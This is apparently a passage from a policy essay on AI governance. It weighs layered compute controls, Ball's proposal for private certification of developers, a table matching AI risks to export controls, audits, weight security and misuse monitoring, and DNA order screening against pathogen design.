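The benefit of layering controls depends on whether the layers fail independently. If three layers each stop 70 per cent of attempts and fail independently, only 2.7 per cent of attempts succeed (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But someone who downloads a published model and runs it on their own chips doesn't need a training run, a hosted model or a cloud account, so they avoid the controls on all three. Adding more rules of the same kind would not help much against that person.

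Chatham House recognises another weakness: gaps appear between countries if each builds its own version of the layers. Its evidence against relying on chip controls is also less clear than it suggests. It cites DeepSeek's competitive models as proof that Chinese companies can adapt to shortages, but DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. A better argument for layers is that they deal with different dangers. Checks on cloud customers can find a barred company that rents chips, and limits on hosted models can stop a criminal who would never train a model.

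### Private governance

Ball doubts that compute controls can govern AI at home. They have mostly been used to deny chips to rivals, and a government has no reason to deny chips to its own economy. It could require chips to inspect their work, but Ball thinks this would at least create a security weakness in every advanced chip, and at worst let the government spy on all AI computing. He points out that hackers linked to China broke into American telephone networks through systems that the law required for wiretaps. People who wanted to avoid inspection could also move to hardware without it.

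He proposes instead that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certification would protect companies from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several bodies would compete, so developers and the government could compare different methods. The bodies would examine the whole company, including its research and security practices, so no one would have to redefine a frontier model each time the technology changed.

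The main difficulty is that the scheme is voluntary. A reckless developer, or one that expects few lawsuits, can stay out, and a foreign developer may be beyond the reach of American courts. Competing certifiers might also attract customers by being lenient, though Ball includes safeguards against this. Government officials would still have to oversee the certifiers, and Ball warns that government agencies tend to adopt new technology slowly and may be short of money.

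Ball's objection to inspecting chips from the inside does not apply to all hardware controls. A register of chip owners or a check on a chip's location would reveal much less about what the owner is computing. Ball supports one domestic measure of this kind, under which the government would relax permit rules for large data centres that meet strict security standards.

### Which control suits which risk

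| Risk | Most suitable control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state trains many frontier models | Export controls on chipmaking equipment and chips | Smuggling, rented chips and domestic production |
| A developer trains a very powerful model without safety tests | Training threshold, backed by chip monitoring | More efficient methods and linked small clusters |
| A developer uses a dangerous model internally | Audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | No effect on developers outside the law's reach |
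| A thief copies a dangerous model, or its developer publishes it | Security for weights and rules on release | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Criminals misuse a hosted model | Customer checks, monitoring of use and criminal law | Loss of privacy, false alarms and a move to private hardware |
| An attacker uses a small specialised model to design a pathogen | Screening of orders for DNA | Suppliers that do not screen |

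Hardware controls suit the dangers in the first two rows, which require a great deal of computing power. They help less with stolen or published models, because anyone who obtains the model benefits from its training without needing the chips used for it. The controls could still limit how many copies run at once, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working together rather than from one correct answer.

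Controls on AI hardware may not work against a small biological model. But an attacker who has designed a pathogen on a laptop still has to make it, and may need to buy DNA from a company that produces it to order. Hendrycks and colleagues note that these companies can screen orders for known pathogens and refuse them. Such screening is a narrow, physical control, like a rule on lithography machines, but it applies to a laboratory supply instead of computing hardware.
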